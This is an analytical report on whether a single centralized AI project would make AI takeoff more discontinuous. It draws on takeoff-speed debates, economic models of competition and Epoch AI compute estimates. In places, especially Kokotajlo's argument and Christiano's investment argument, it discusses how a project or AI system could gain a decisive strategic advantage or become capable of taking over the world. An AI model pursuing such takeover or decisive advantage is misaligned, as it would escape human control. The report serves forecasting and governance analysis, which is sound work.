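# Whether centralizing AI development into one project would make takeoff more discontinuous

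## What a discontinuous takeoff is and what centralizing AI development would mean

Takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly human-level ability at important work, such as scientific research or engineering, to ability far beyond any person's. Nobody knows how long it would last, and researchers disagree about its shape. Some expect capability to climb through every level in between, perhaps very quickly. Others expect a discontinuous jump, in which the best system is a capable assistant one month and outclasses whole research departments the next. The difference matters for safety because only a gradual climb would give engineers weaker systems on which to test their methods and governments some warning.

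The shape of takeoff might depend on how many organizations build the AI. In late 2026 several companies compete to build the most capable AI, and some people would like to replace them with a single project, meaning one organization that does all frontier AI development within a country, an alliance or the world. (The frontier means the most capable AI systems that exist, whether or not their developers have released them.) Some argue that a single project would make takeoff more discontinuous because competition keeps progress smooth. Others answer that a project without rivals would be free to go slowly.

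### Speed and discontinuity

A takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous. Suppose AI capability on some test has risen by one point a month for years. In one future, progress speeds up, with each month's gain 25% larger than the last. In another, progress continues at one point a month for eleven months, and in the twelfth a developer unveils a system that scores 43 points higher than any before it.

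| Month | Steep but unbroken curve | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.8 | 3 |
| 6 | 11.3 | 6 |
| 9 | 25.8 | 9 |
| 11 | 42.6 | 11 |
| 12 | 54.2 | 54 |

Both futures finish the year at about 54 points, compared with 12 at the old pace. On the steep curve, people could study a 20-point system in the eighth month and a 33-point system in the tenth, whereas the other future had no systems between 11 and 54 points. The steep curve's last monthly gain is 11.6 points, nearly a year of progress at the old pace, but it follows a gain of 9.3, so it would not have surprised anyone who was watching.

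AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, gives a way to measure the size of a jump in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018). AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The group defines a discontinuity as a technological advance that pushes a measure of progress substantially above what past progress would predict. It measures the jump by the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. Its example is computer chess, where ratings jumped in 2007 by a little over five years' worth of progress. The 43-point release in the table ends up 42 points above the old trend, which at twelve points a year is a discontinuity of three and a half years.

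Identifying a discontinuity requires deciding what the past trend was, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it uses judgment there. If an observer extends the old straight line, the steep curve also ends the year 42 points above it. An observer who notices by the sixth month that each gain is a quarter larger than the last, and extends that pattern, will find no discontinuity. The same ambiguity affects the most discussed cause of a fast takeoff, AI systems that speed up the research that produces better AI systems. AI Impacts concluded that this feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, but that with quick enough growth it would look much like one to the people living through it.

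The same leap also counts as fewer years of progress as progress speeds up. A 43-point release just after the steep curve's twelfth month would be worth less than four months of progress at that month's pace, down from three and a half years at the earlier pace. This may already be happening. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's claim that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. If capability is also rising twice as fast, a leap that counted as a year of progress in 2025 counts as six months now, even though it is just as large and safety researchers have no more time to absorb it.

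AI Impacts found that jumps of more than ten years of progress were rare among measures with some history. It left out measures that start from zero, because any first step on them would count as infinitely many years of progress. It knew of no convincing argument that AGI would be an exception, though it called the question open. It last updated that assessment in May 2020, two and a half years before ChatGPT.

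### Three things that can jump

"Takeoff would jump" can mean several things, and the effect of a single project depends on which one the speaker has in mind.

The frontier itself can jump when a developer builds a system far better than any before it. The public frontier is the most capable set of systems that people outside the developer can use or test. It can jump without any new technical advance, for example when a company releases a system it has had for a year. A developer's internal lead is the distance between its best unreleased system and the public frontier.

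The leader's advantage over everyone else can also grow enormously without any break in the frontier. On the steep curve in the table, a developer three months ahead of its nearest rival leads by about 4 points early in the year and 28 points at the end.

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model in 2026 shows that a developer's internal lead can grow while its advantage over rivals shrinks. Anthropic held the model back for four months, as Constantin (2026) reported in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*. This gave it an internal lead of up to four months, or less if outsiders could test the model before its release. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the delay from February to June probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. Both the delay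 and the lead are Anthropic's own claims.

A single project could affect each of these differently, and it might either speed up or slow down the frontier. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging the Western developers, weighs the speed-up from pooling their AI chips against the slowdown from bureaucracy and the loss of independent ideas, but does not conclude which would be larger.

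Forethought is more definite about the public frontier. Competing firms have a strong incentive to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money. A single project would lack that incentive, so Forethought expects the rest of the world to get less access to advanced AI. Outsiders might then see progress in rarer and larger steps. For example, if a project improved by one point every month but showed its work to the public only once a year, the public would see twelve-point jumps even though progress inside the project was steady.

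Merging the American labs would immediately widen the leader's advantage over its nearest competitor, even without any technical progress. Today an American lab's nearest competitor is usually another American lab. After a merger, it would be a Chinese lab, which is further behind. A worldwide monopoly would have no competitors, and everyone outside it would have only what the project chose to release.

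### Forms of centralization

The most discussed version is a merged national project, in which a government would combine the chips, staff and models of its leading companies, or of its allies' companies as well, and close or absorb any rival effort. Forethought's "Western project" is one example. Public ownership alone would not create a single project. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants to take the technology out of the hands of "oligarchs", but a state could do that by buying three AI companies and leaving them to compete as separate projects.

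An international monopoly would go further. Governments would found a joint institution, agree that nobody else may build frontier AI, and check that nobody does. The hard part is membership, since an institution without China would leave out a frontier developer.

Governments could also centralize only the largest training runs, measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. One body would have the sole right to train models above some compute limit. Private companies would continue to train smaller models, and they might also build products on top of the central ones. The monopoly would control the frontier only as long as raw compute determined who was ahead. If better methods let a small run match a large one, private companies could reach the frontier without exceeding the limit.

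A shared speed limit is meant to achieve the same restraint as a merger, but it centralizes only the decision about pace and leaves the rival firms separate. Amodei (2026) proposes such a limit for the United States in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the terms. A developer with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency would also set capability thresholds, and regulators could block models that crossed them without matching gains in safety.

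People disagree about whether a speed limit would leave the number of firms unchanged. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but smaller developers cannot. Amodei would apply the rules only to frontier companies, which partly answers the objection. But a small firm that wants to reach the frontier would still face those costs once it got there, so a speed limit might reduce the competition it is supposed to preserve.

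### How things stand in late 2026

AI development is now split among competing projects. In the United States, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compete at or near the frontier, and Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI are also developing AI. Several Chinese labs follow. In a November essay, Amodei wrote that the leading American developers were often only a few months apart and the large Chinese ones six to twelve months behind Anthropic, according to Dima (2026), *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, which relies on the news agency AFP. Amodei has an interest in the answer, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives an outside estimate in the same range, about six to seven months. It estimates that the gap would be thirteen to fourteen months if Chinese labs could not follow the Americans so closely, for instance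 by learning from their released models. On that estimate, the race is close partly because the leaders release what they build.

The companies have recently asked for limits, but under their proposals they would remain separate. On 30 November 2026, Amodei published his outline for legislation and OpenAI's founders published *People must remain in control of the future*. *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared capability thresholds that no lab may pass without showing adequate safeguards, within "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed". Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

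Governments have moved less. Ya Libnan's reprint notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slower pace, there were no new laws, only a voluntary accord that the labs had signed at the White House in September. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, first met in October and commissioned a report on AI risks. November's elections gave the Democrats large majorities in Congress, but President Trump opposes binding AI regulation. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate, against 56 Democratic seats, and 290 in the House, against at least 250. A law forcing the companies to merge would need the same votes unless the president supported it.

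### Two claims and what could count as evidence

People who expect a single project to make takeoff more discontinuous argue that competition keeps progress gradual. When several firms have similar capabilities, each has to use small improvements as soon as it can, or it loses customers and talent to firms that do. The best system is therefore never much better than the second best, or than the best system a few months earlier. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument. A single project would not face that pressure, so it could save up improvements, keep them secret, and use a whole industry's chips on one system.

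People who expect centralization to make takeoff less discontinuous argue that competition makes developers hurry, because any developer that stops to test its system gives its rivals time to gain on it. OpenAI says its pause in September, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to do safety work, came "at a real competitive cost". A project with no close rivals could stop for a year without being overtaken. Forethought adds that a merger that speeds up American development might even reduce racing, because a larger lead over China would leave more time to slow down later.

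These two positions contradict each other less than they seem to. The market argument is about what a single project could do, and the argument from restraint is about what it would choose to do. They also fit different quantities, the departure from the old trend and the size of the jump outsiders see. If progress used to run at twelve points a year, and a single project publishes nothing for a year and then releases a system six points better, it has moved at half the old speed. That is not a discontinuity relative to the old trend, but outsiders who had seen no progress for a year would still call it a jump.

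No country has run frontier AI as a single project, so the evidence has to be indirect. AI companies' record shows how large the advances are when firms compete, and how much the firms keep to themselves. Calculations can set an upper limit on how much pooling chips would add. Secret, state-run and monopoly projects in other technologies provide historical comparisons, but the sample may be biased because people remember the spectacular ones.

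A developer's willingness to slow down is harder to measure. Game-theoretic models can show when a developer with a given lead would slow down, but the results depend on payoffs the modelers choose. Real pauses are better evidence, though those of 2026 are mixed. Stopping hurt OpenAI and Anthropic, but both stopped even with rivals close behind. In a project without rivals, the founders' instructions would matter more than the market. Forethought warns that if a government merges its country's AI companies to beat China, slowing down at the crucial moment may become politically harder, even with a longer lead.

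## The argument that competing firms keep progress smooth

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano argued for gradual progress, against people who expected AI to leap from modest usefulness to world-changing power. Competition between developers was one of his reasons, though he was not writing about mergers. He forecast that the world economy would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, as the blogger Scott Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff is very fast. It is also continuous, since the economy goes through a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling.

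### The premises, with many developers and with one

Christiano did not number his steps, but the argument needs about five.

1. For almost any powerful system, a slightly worse version is easier to build.
2. The slightly worse version is almost as useful, so it already pays.
3. Many groups are trying to build such systems. This premise simply is the existence of many developers.
4. As soon as a version would pay for itself, some group notices, raises the money and builds it. This depends heavily on there being many developers, because any one of them might be slow, poor or mistaken.
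5. The group that builds it puts it to use straight away, since waiting would hand the profit to someone else. This also needs many developers.

On this argument, the world will contain a very powerful AI before anyone has an incredibly powerful one. Christiano also put the point in terms of money. Suppose a developer can raise enough to train a system capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, half that sum would have bought a system that could transform the world and earn enormous profits in the meantime, so someone would have made that investment.

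If there is only one developer, the two premises about technology still hold. Engineers in a single project would still find the worse version easier to build. They would also have reasons to build it that don't depend on competition, since they need smaller models to test their methods on and each model can help with the research for the next. A profit-seeking project would also want six months of extra revenue. So a single project would not automatically skip the intermediate systems.

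When one of several competing companies saves its chips for a single huge training run, a rival can train a middle-sized model and sell it. If a centralized project skipped the middle-sized model, no rival would be there to build it. The project could also build that model and keep it secret.

In a later exchange, Christiano named two circumstances in which he would expect more abrupt progress. One was a sudden leap in spending, such as a field that had spent $100 billion on research in its whole history spending $1 trillion in a single year. The other was a period in which people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or could not for reasons unrelated to the AI's abilities, and then one day changed their minds. He thought a hard takeoff very likely in that case. He did not have a single project in mind, but one could bring about either circumstance more easily than competing firms could.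 Competing investors tend to raise their spending as each step proves profitable, whereas a government can multiply a budget in one vote. Rivals would also find it hard to sustain a ban on AI-assisted research, while a single project could impose one on itself and later lift it.

### Methods that do little until they work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has argued for a sudden takeoff since at least 2008, went through Christiano's essay line by line in September 2021, then argued with him for several hours in a chat channel. Yudkowsky did not dispute that powerful systems have precursors, but he argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have 95% of the effect, or even 10%.

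His comparison was a nuclear chain reaction. Each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the reaction grows or dies out depending on whether the multiplication factor is above or below one. With a factor of 0.999, a burst of neutrons shrinks to about one part in 22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations. With a factor of 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. The engineering of the two reactors is almost identical. Likewise, the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not just slightly slower aircraft.

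Yudkowsky also drew on human evolution, pointing out that chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Alexander adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to a species that took over the planet.

Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. A trait that nobody is trying to improve can change suddenly once it starts to matter. Alexander illustrates this with a company that has no sales department. It designs better and better products for years but sells almost none, then hires salespeople and sells millions. AI companies are always trying to make their systems more useful, so they should not miss such an easy gain for long. Alexander was convinced that the chimpanzee comparison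 deserves little weight.

This reply implies that a single project could make progress less smooth. Competing companies serve many kinds of customer, and together they work on most of the abilities that anyone will pay for. A state project might concentrate on a few, such as weapons design or automated research, and neglect the rest. As in the chimpanzee case, the neglected abilities could then improve abruptly when the project's managers turned to them. This matters less to the extent that general training improves all abilities at once.

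Yudkowsky's other objection was that markets miss opportunities. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", an important truth that people could know but few do. In his reading, Christiano was assuming that there were no such secrets on the path to advanced AI, so nobody could spend a billion dollars on the decisive method before somebody else had spent a hundred million on it. Yudkowsky thought companies in real industries were much less alert. His example was AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat a leading professional at the board game Go in 2016. Software companies were spending billions at the time, but he knew of no other team of about fifteen people with a large company's chips that was trying to build anything similar.

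Christiano agreed that progress in computer Go had jumped. Go programs had improved by about one stone (a unit of playing strength) a year from 1980 to 2015. He first estimated that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, was about six years ahead of that trend, then revised this to perhaps ten. He thought Go had jumped because hardly anyone had spent money on it before a large laboratory took it up. He expected trillions of dollars to go into AI before the decisive systems arrived, so the easy gains would already be gone. Individual projects would still have sudden successes as they discovered what others knew, but the best system in the world would rarely improve suddenly.

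The amount of investment therefore matters at least as much as the number of firms. Merging companies that already spend heavily would not make AI as thinly funded as computer Go was. It might have that effect in particular areas of AI, if the merged project dropped research that one of the firms had been funding.

The exchange did not settle the matter. Christiano asked for predictions that would distinguish the two views before the end, but Yudkowsky had few because his view allowed for years of smooth progress first. Alexander reports that Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

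If the decisive method is a threshold, as Yudkowsky thinks, competition was never keeping the frontier smooth, and merging the firms would do little to make progress less smooth. The claim that a single project would make takeoff more discontinuous therefore depends on something close to Christiano's view of the technology. Yudkowsky's view allows only a weaker claim about timing. Many teams with different ideas might find the method early, when chips are scarcer, while one project following an official plan might find it later, when far more chips are available, and scale it up at once. But a single project could also decide not to use the new method, which would be harder for competing firms, so the net effect is unclear.

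### Steep curves that look like jumps

AI systems that improve AI are the usual reason for expecting a threshold. Christiano's answer was that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. *Modelling Continuous Progress* (2020), a blog post, turns the disagreement into an equation for a system's intelligence, *I*:

dI/dt = cI + s · f(I) · I²

The first term is the contribution of outside researchers, which has constant strength *c* and on its own gives ordinary exponential growth. The second is the system's contribution to its own improvement, and *s* sets the strength of that feedback. The function *f* is the fraction of its intelligence that the system can usefully apply to improving itself. It rises from near 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve centred on the level of AGI. If the curve is a vertical step, there is no feedback until the system reaches AGI,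 and then it starts at full strength, as in Yudkowsky's picture. If the curve is shallow, the feedback grows gradually.

The author ran both cases with strong feedback and scaled the results to today's economy, while calling that scaling irresponsible. With a shallow S, output doubled in nine years, then four, then about one. With a vertical step, it doubled in 23 years, then another 23, then about one. Growth also picked up earlier in the shallow case. The results follow fairly directly from the shape chosen for *f*, so they are not evidence about which shape is right. They show that Christiano's pattern of doublings is compatible with explosive growth at the end.

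A comment by the author under the post is more relevant to centralization. If the curve is steep enough, a lead of a few months becomes so large that one project seems to outsiders to take off suddenly, which the author calls a "practical discontinuity". Whether this happens depends on how long a leader can stay ahead.

### How long a leader stays ahead

In 2019 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a leader could keep its advantage even in a gradual takeoff. He was worried about a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), a lead big enough to take over the world. He thought a 30-year technological lead had probably been enough since the Industrial Revolution. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months would be enough. Leads that long are reasonably common in technology, and a company that kept its discoveries secret might preserve one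 for the few years that takeoff lasted.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo withdrew the argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. In his simplified model, projects discover ideas, and the more ideas a project has, the faster it finds new ones. A project can keep each idea to itself or share it with everyone.

If every project keeps all its discoveries to itself, the leader's stock of ideas pulls further ahead of the follower's, but its lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they are still three seconds apart at full speed. If the leader instead makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally.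 The distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

A leader that produces a small part of general progress loses its time lead as general progress speeds up. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century. When a commenter said that the original essay's core claim still held, he replied that the correction led to something close to the opposite conclusion, at least when many organizations share in the takeoff.

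The same reasoning implies the opposite for a project that makes nearly all the progress itself. Suppose a leader is three years ahead in a field that produces 100 ideas a year, so its lead is 300 ideas. Progress then speeds up tenfold, and the leader gains 1,000 ideas a year. The follower finds nothing on its own and gets only what is public. After one year, the size of the lead depends on how much of the leader's progress is its own and stays secret.

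| Share of new ideas the leader finds and keeps | Leader's advantage in ideas | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 5 months |
| 30% | 600 | 10 months |
| 50% | 800 | 1.6 years |
| 70% | 1,000 | 3.3 years |
| 90% | 1,200 | 12 years |

If the leading project does about two-thirds of the research, its lead after a year is still three years. Above that share the lead grows, and at 90% it quadruples. This is mostly because the follower slows down when a single project does nearly all the research and publishes none of it, which leaves the follower with less to build on.

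Kokotajlo still thought that one company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage. The table gives this limited support. With a 30% share, the lead falls to ten months in the first year and takes six years to return to three years. A merged national project could have a much larger share, and a worldwide monopoly would have no follower.

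Leaks would change the result more than anything else. If half of the ideas that the 90% project tried to keep secret had leaked by the end of the year, the follower would need 16 months to catch up instead of 12 years, and the lead would be less than half what it was at the start. Copying released products also helps followers catch up. ChinaTalk estimates that the Chinese labs' lag would roughly double if they could not follow the Americans so closely, which is a rough measure of how much a leader could gain from secrecy.

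A large lead does not make progress at the frontier discontinuous, because a project can be twelve years ahead of the next one while improving by small steps every week.

### What a monopolist gains from a better product

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less incentive than a newcomer to improve its products. A monopolist that invents something better mostly replaces profits it was already earning, whereas a newcomer has no existing profits to replace. Economists call this the replacement effect.

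Suppose a product costs $60 a unit to make, and customers would buy 100 units if it were free and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. In a competitive market, sellers charge $60 and make no profit. An inventor who cuts the cost to $50 can charge just under $60, sell 40 units and earn $400. A monopolist with the same $60 cost would already be charging its most profitable price, $80, and earning $400. With the new method it would charge $75 and earn $625, a gain of only $225.

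This implies larger steps only if each launch has a fixed cost. Without one, the monopolist would launch every improvement, because each still adds something to its profits. If launching any improvement costs $300, the inventor in the competitive market launches as soon as the saving reaches $7.50 a unit, while the monopolist waits until it is about $13. The monopolist's customers would see fewer improvements, each nearly twice as large. A launch cost is a reasonable assumption for AI, because training and testing a frontier model is expensive.

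The replacement effect applies to developers that seek profit, and a government might not. A public agency that sold the product at cost and counted its customers' savings as its own gain would value the same invention at $450, more than either business would, so it would launch at least as readily as the competitive inventor. But an agency that counted only the military value of its work might not launch any products.

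Arrow's comparison also leaves out how long the reward lasts. The inventor keeps earning the $400 only until a rival finds an even cheaper method, which might happen soon if competition is very intense. Joseph Schumpeter had argued earlier that firms need some market power to make innovation worth the expense. In 2005, Philippe Aghion and colleagues combined the two ideas in a theory where innovation first rises with competition and then falls, forming an inverted U.

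In their model, each industry has two firms, which may be level or one step apart. When they are level, tougher competition cuts the profits they make by staying put, so both try harder to get ahead. When one has fallen behind, tougher competition cuts the profits it would make by catching up, so it tries less hard. If competition is weak, industries spend most of their time with the firms level, and more competition increases innovation. If competition is already fierce, most industries have a leader and a discouraged laggard, and more competition reduces innovation. They found this inverted U in British industries between 1973 and 1994, using patents to measure innovation.

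The leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart, which resembles the level case. On this theory, a merger would remove a strong reason to innovate, and the frontier would probably advance more slowly. The theory can't be used to predict whether the frontier would advance in jumps, because every innovation in the model is assumed to move a firm forward by the same amount. The inverted U therefore bears on whether competition drives innovation but not on whether it keeps innovation smooth, though people sometimes treat these as the same claim.

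### Competing firms that jump together

*Endogenous Growth and Cycles with a Continuum of Technologies* (Horii, 2001) addresses the size of the steps in technological progress. It models a growing economy in which many private firms compete, new firms can enter freely, and each new firm chooses one technology from a continuous range. More productive technologies earn higher profits, but developing products with familiar technologies is cheaper because earlier firms' research has added to public knowledge about them.

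A firm's research also helps firms using other technologies, but less so the more the technologies differ. In Horii's formula, a firm's research adds one unit of knowledge about its own technology and μ × (lower productivity / higher productivity)^δ units about any other. Here μ is the portion of knowledge that is not specific to one technology, and δ sets how quickly the benefit shrinks as the productivity gap widens. If μ is 0.5 and δ is 2, the research adds 0.41 units of knowledge about a technology that is 10% more productive, but only 0.125 units about one that is twice as productive.

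Horii found two self-sustaining patterns of growth. In the smooth one, each new firm adopts a technology slightly better than the previous one. This is its best choice as long as other firms do the same, because nobody has built up special knowledge of any single technology.

In the other, all the new firms adopt the same technology for a while. Their research makes it cheaper to use, so every newcomer has a good reason to adopt it too, even though better technologies are available. Eventually further experience saves them little. Meanwhile, knowledge has spilled over to more advanced technologies, and switching to a significantly better one becomes profitable for newcomers. The cycle then starts again, without any firm being a monopolist or keeping secrets.

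This is a counterexample to the idea that competition is enough to make progress smooth. The same pattern might occur in AI, because the leading developers all build on the transformer, a type of neural network that dates from 2017, and have spent years learning how to get the most out of it. An alternative could be better in principle but not worth pursuing for any one company until the know-how to use it well exists.

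The switch in Horii's model is less dramatic than a discontinuous takeoff. Firms jump to a new technology, but growth slows at first because the technology is unfamiliar, then speeds up as they gain experience. Average technological progress also tends to be slower than on the smooth path. If AI followed this pattern, firms would jump to new methods, but capability might grow slowly for a while before climbing steeply.

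Horii did not study an economy with a single developer, so his model can't be used to compare one developer with many. His competing firms cannot choose between the two patterns, since each takes the others' behaviour as given. A single developer would probably benefit from all its own spillovers and be able to choose either pattern, including the smooth one.

### Which versions of the claim survive

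The argument is strongest for the public frontier, where it assumes only that a single project would be under no pressure to release each improvement. By Arrow's reasoning, a commercial monopoly has a reason to wait even if it has no interest in secrecy. The argument fails if the project's founders require it to publish or sell regularly, because that requirement can lead to regular releases just as competition can.

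The claim that centralization would make takeoff more discontinuous holds for the leader's advantage over everyone else if the merged project does most of the world's relevant research and keeps most of it to itself. A merged American project could fail the first condition if a strong Chinese industry remained outside it, and the second if it leaked heavily. In either case, the merger could make the leader's lead look larger for a year or two without making it last.

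For the frontier itself, the claim is only about what centralization makes possible. Competing firms make it hard for any one decision to produce a gap in the sequence of systems. A single project could produce one by suddenly multiplying its budget, by suspending and then resuming AI-assisted research, or by ignoring an ability for years, but it could equally well take small steps. The size of the gap its chips would allow can be calculated.

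## Calculating what pooled compute and fewer releases would change

A merged project would take over the chips of the companies it replaced, so its immediate gain depends on how those companies divide the chips today. The research institute Epoch AI has published estimates of both the division and the gain. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, July 2025) estimates how large a training run the US government could manage by the end of 2027 if it made AI a national project.

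### Epoch's estimate of a national project

Berg and Ho assumed that the government would start the project, consolidate the private sector's AI chips, and spend as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, or about $122 billion a year in today's economy. Apollo peaked at 0.8%, or about $244 billion.

The estimate assumes that a project spends the Apollo budget three years in a row, with a fifth of the money going to costs other than hardware. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, performs about 22 billion operations per second for each dollar of its price, and the estimate assumes that this figure improves by 30% each year. It also assumes that the chips run at 40% of their top speed and use a less precise number format that doubles the speed. A run that used every chip for 100 days would then come to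 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

As a check, Berg and Ho extended the trend in Nvidia's sales instead. This gave a similar budget, about $230 billion a year, so private companies were already on course to spend Apollo-scale sums. Together with existing hardware, the purchases would equal 27 million H100s, enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ lies between the two results. It is about 500 times the compute used for xAI's Grok 3, the largest run at the time, and 10,000 times that used for GPT-4. They concluded that a national project could bring the growth of training compute forward by about two years. Most of the acceleration comes from giving all the chips to one run, since the market would have bought roughly the same chips anyway.

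They expected electricity to be less of an obstacle than chips. They estimated that the 27 million H100 equivalents would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power stations above 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build, but American companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first.

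The power estimate now looks low. Chips equal to 15 million H100s need more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At that ratio, 27 million would need more than 18 gigawatts. Berg and Ho expected chips to become 40% more energy-efficient each year, which would close some of the gap. A project could also spread a run over several sites.

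Berg and Ho's main caveat was that preparing for a much larger run takes time. Engineers first do experiments and "derisking" runs, which test whether a method still works at a greater scale, and some of these have to wait for the results of others. Berg and Ho suggested that this was partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more people than expected. They also warned that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips and that a huge government order could push up prices. Their figure for 2027 is what the hardware would allow without any of these problems.

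### The size of the pooling step

In a footnote, Berg and Ho estimated that consolidation without extra power would give the largest project four to five times as much compute as before. Training compute has been growing by about that factor every year, so they put the gain at about one year of growth. They expected it to show up "at some point" rather than immediately.

Newer median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) put OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind's at 1.58 million, Anthropic's at 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab's at 1.00 million, and SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI) at 0.62 million. These total 6.1 million, or 3.5 times OpenAI's amount. Compute that quadruples every year grows that much in eleven months. The ratio is rough because the estimate for DeepMind alone ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

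A year of compute growth produces less than a year of AI progress, because better methods contribute too. Converting one into the other is easier with a single scale of ability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that multiplying training compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points.

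On those figures, pooling the five labs' chips would add about 8 points, or half a year of progress. The conversion is reasonably consistent with the record. Quadrupling compute each year adds 9 points a year, and if methods also become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, that adds another 7.

A project could do more research and larger training runs with the same chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and serving customers, so a project that served nobody could double its research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. A project that used all its research chips for one 100-day training run would put 27% of its annual research compute into that run.

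The table applies these shares to all five labs, using rough arithmetic on the published figures. The last two rows are deliberately extreme.

| What the project does | Training compute compared with OpenAI's | Gain in ECI points | Time to gain as much at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pools the five labs' chips and uses them as the labs do | 3.5 times | 8 | 6.5 months |
| Also stops serving customers | 7 times | 13 | 10 months |
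| Serves customers, but puts all research chips into one 100-day run | 10 times | 15 | 12 months |
| Puts every working AI chip in the world into one 100-day run | 50 times | 25 | 20 months |

The last row uses an estimate of 16 million working H100 equivalents worldwide, from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Even a project with all of that compute, and no customers or experiments, would gain less than two years of past progress. AI Impacts' example, a jump in computer chess, was worth about five years of progress. An ordinary merger would produce a much smaller step, and the need for test runs would spread it out.

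The step could be larger if the labs already know methods that need more chips than any of them has. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which extra compute both enlarges the run and lets it make full use of better methods. The step would then double from 8 points to 16. Better methods have so far helped large runs more than small ones, which is some evidence in this direction.

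Government money would add less than seemed likely in 2025. Epoch AI expects total spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3% of US GDP and nearly four times the share spent on Apollo. An Apollo-scale project would therefore spend less than the industry it replaced.

Pooling may also be worth less the longer a government waits. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding chips faster than the world as a whole. Epoch calculates that if they began with a fifth of the world's AI compute and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would use about 80% of the total within five years. If two equal companies had nearly all the chips, merging them would give the project only twice the compute of either one, adding 4.5 points.

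OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips, so a government pooling compute would also need the chips' owners to redirect it. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71% of the world's AI compute.

### Fewer releases and larger visible steps

Less frequent releases could do more than pooled compute to enlarge the jumps in capability that outsiders see. The following example uses simple arithmetic on assumed values and is not a published forecast.

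Suppose the frontier gains 15 ECI points a year and four equally good labs each release a model every six months, at evenly spaced times. The public gets eight releases a year, about one every six and a half weeks, and each moves the public frontier by about 1.9 points. If one project replaces the labs, improves at the same pace and releases once a year, each release moves the public frontier by 15 points. That is nearly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8.

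| Developers and releases | Progress per year | Time between steps | Size of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal labs, evenly spaced | 15 points | 6.5 weeks | 1.9 points |
| Four equal labs, releasing in pairs on the same day | 15 points | 3 months | 3.75 points |
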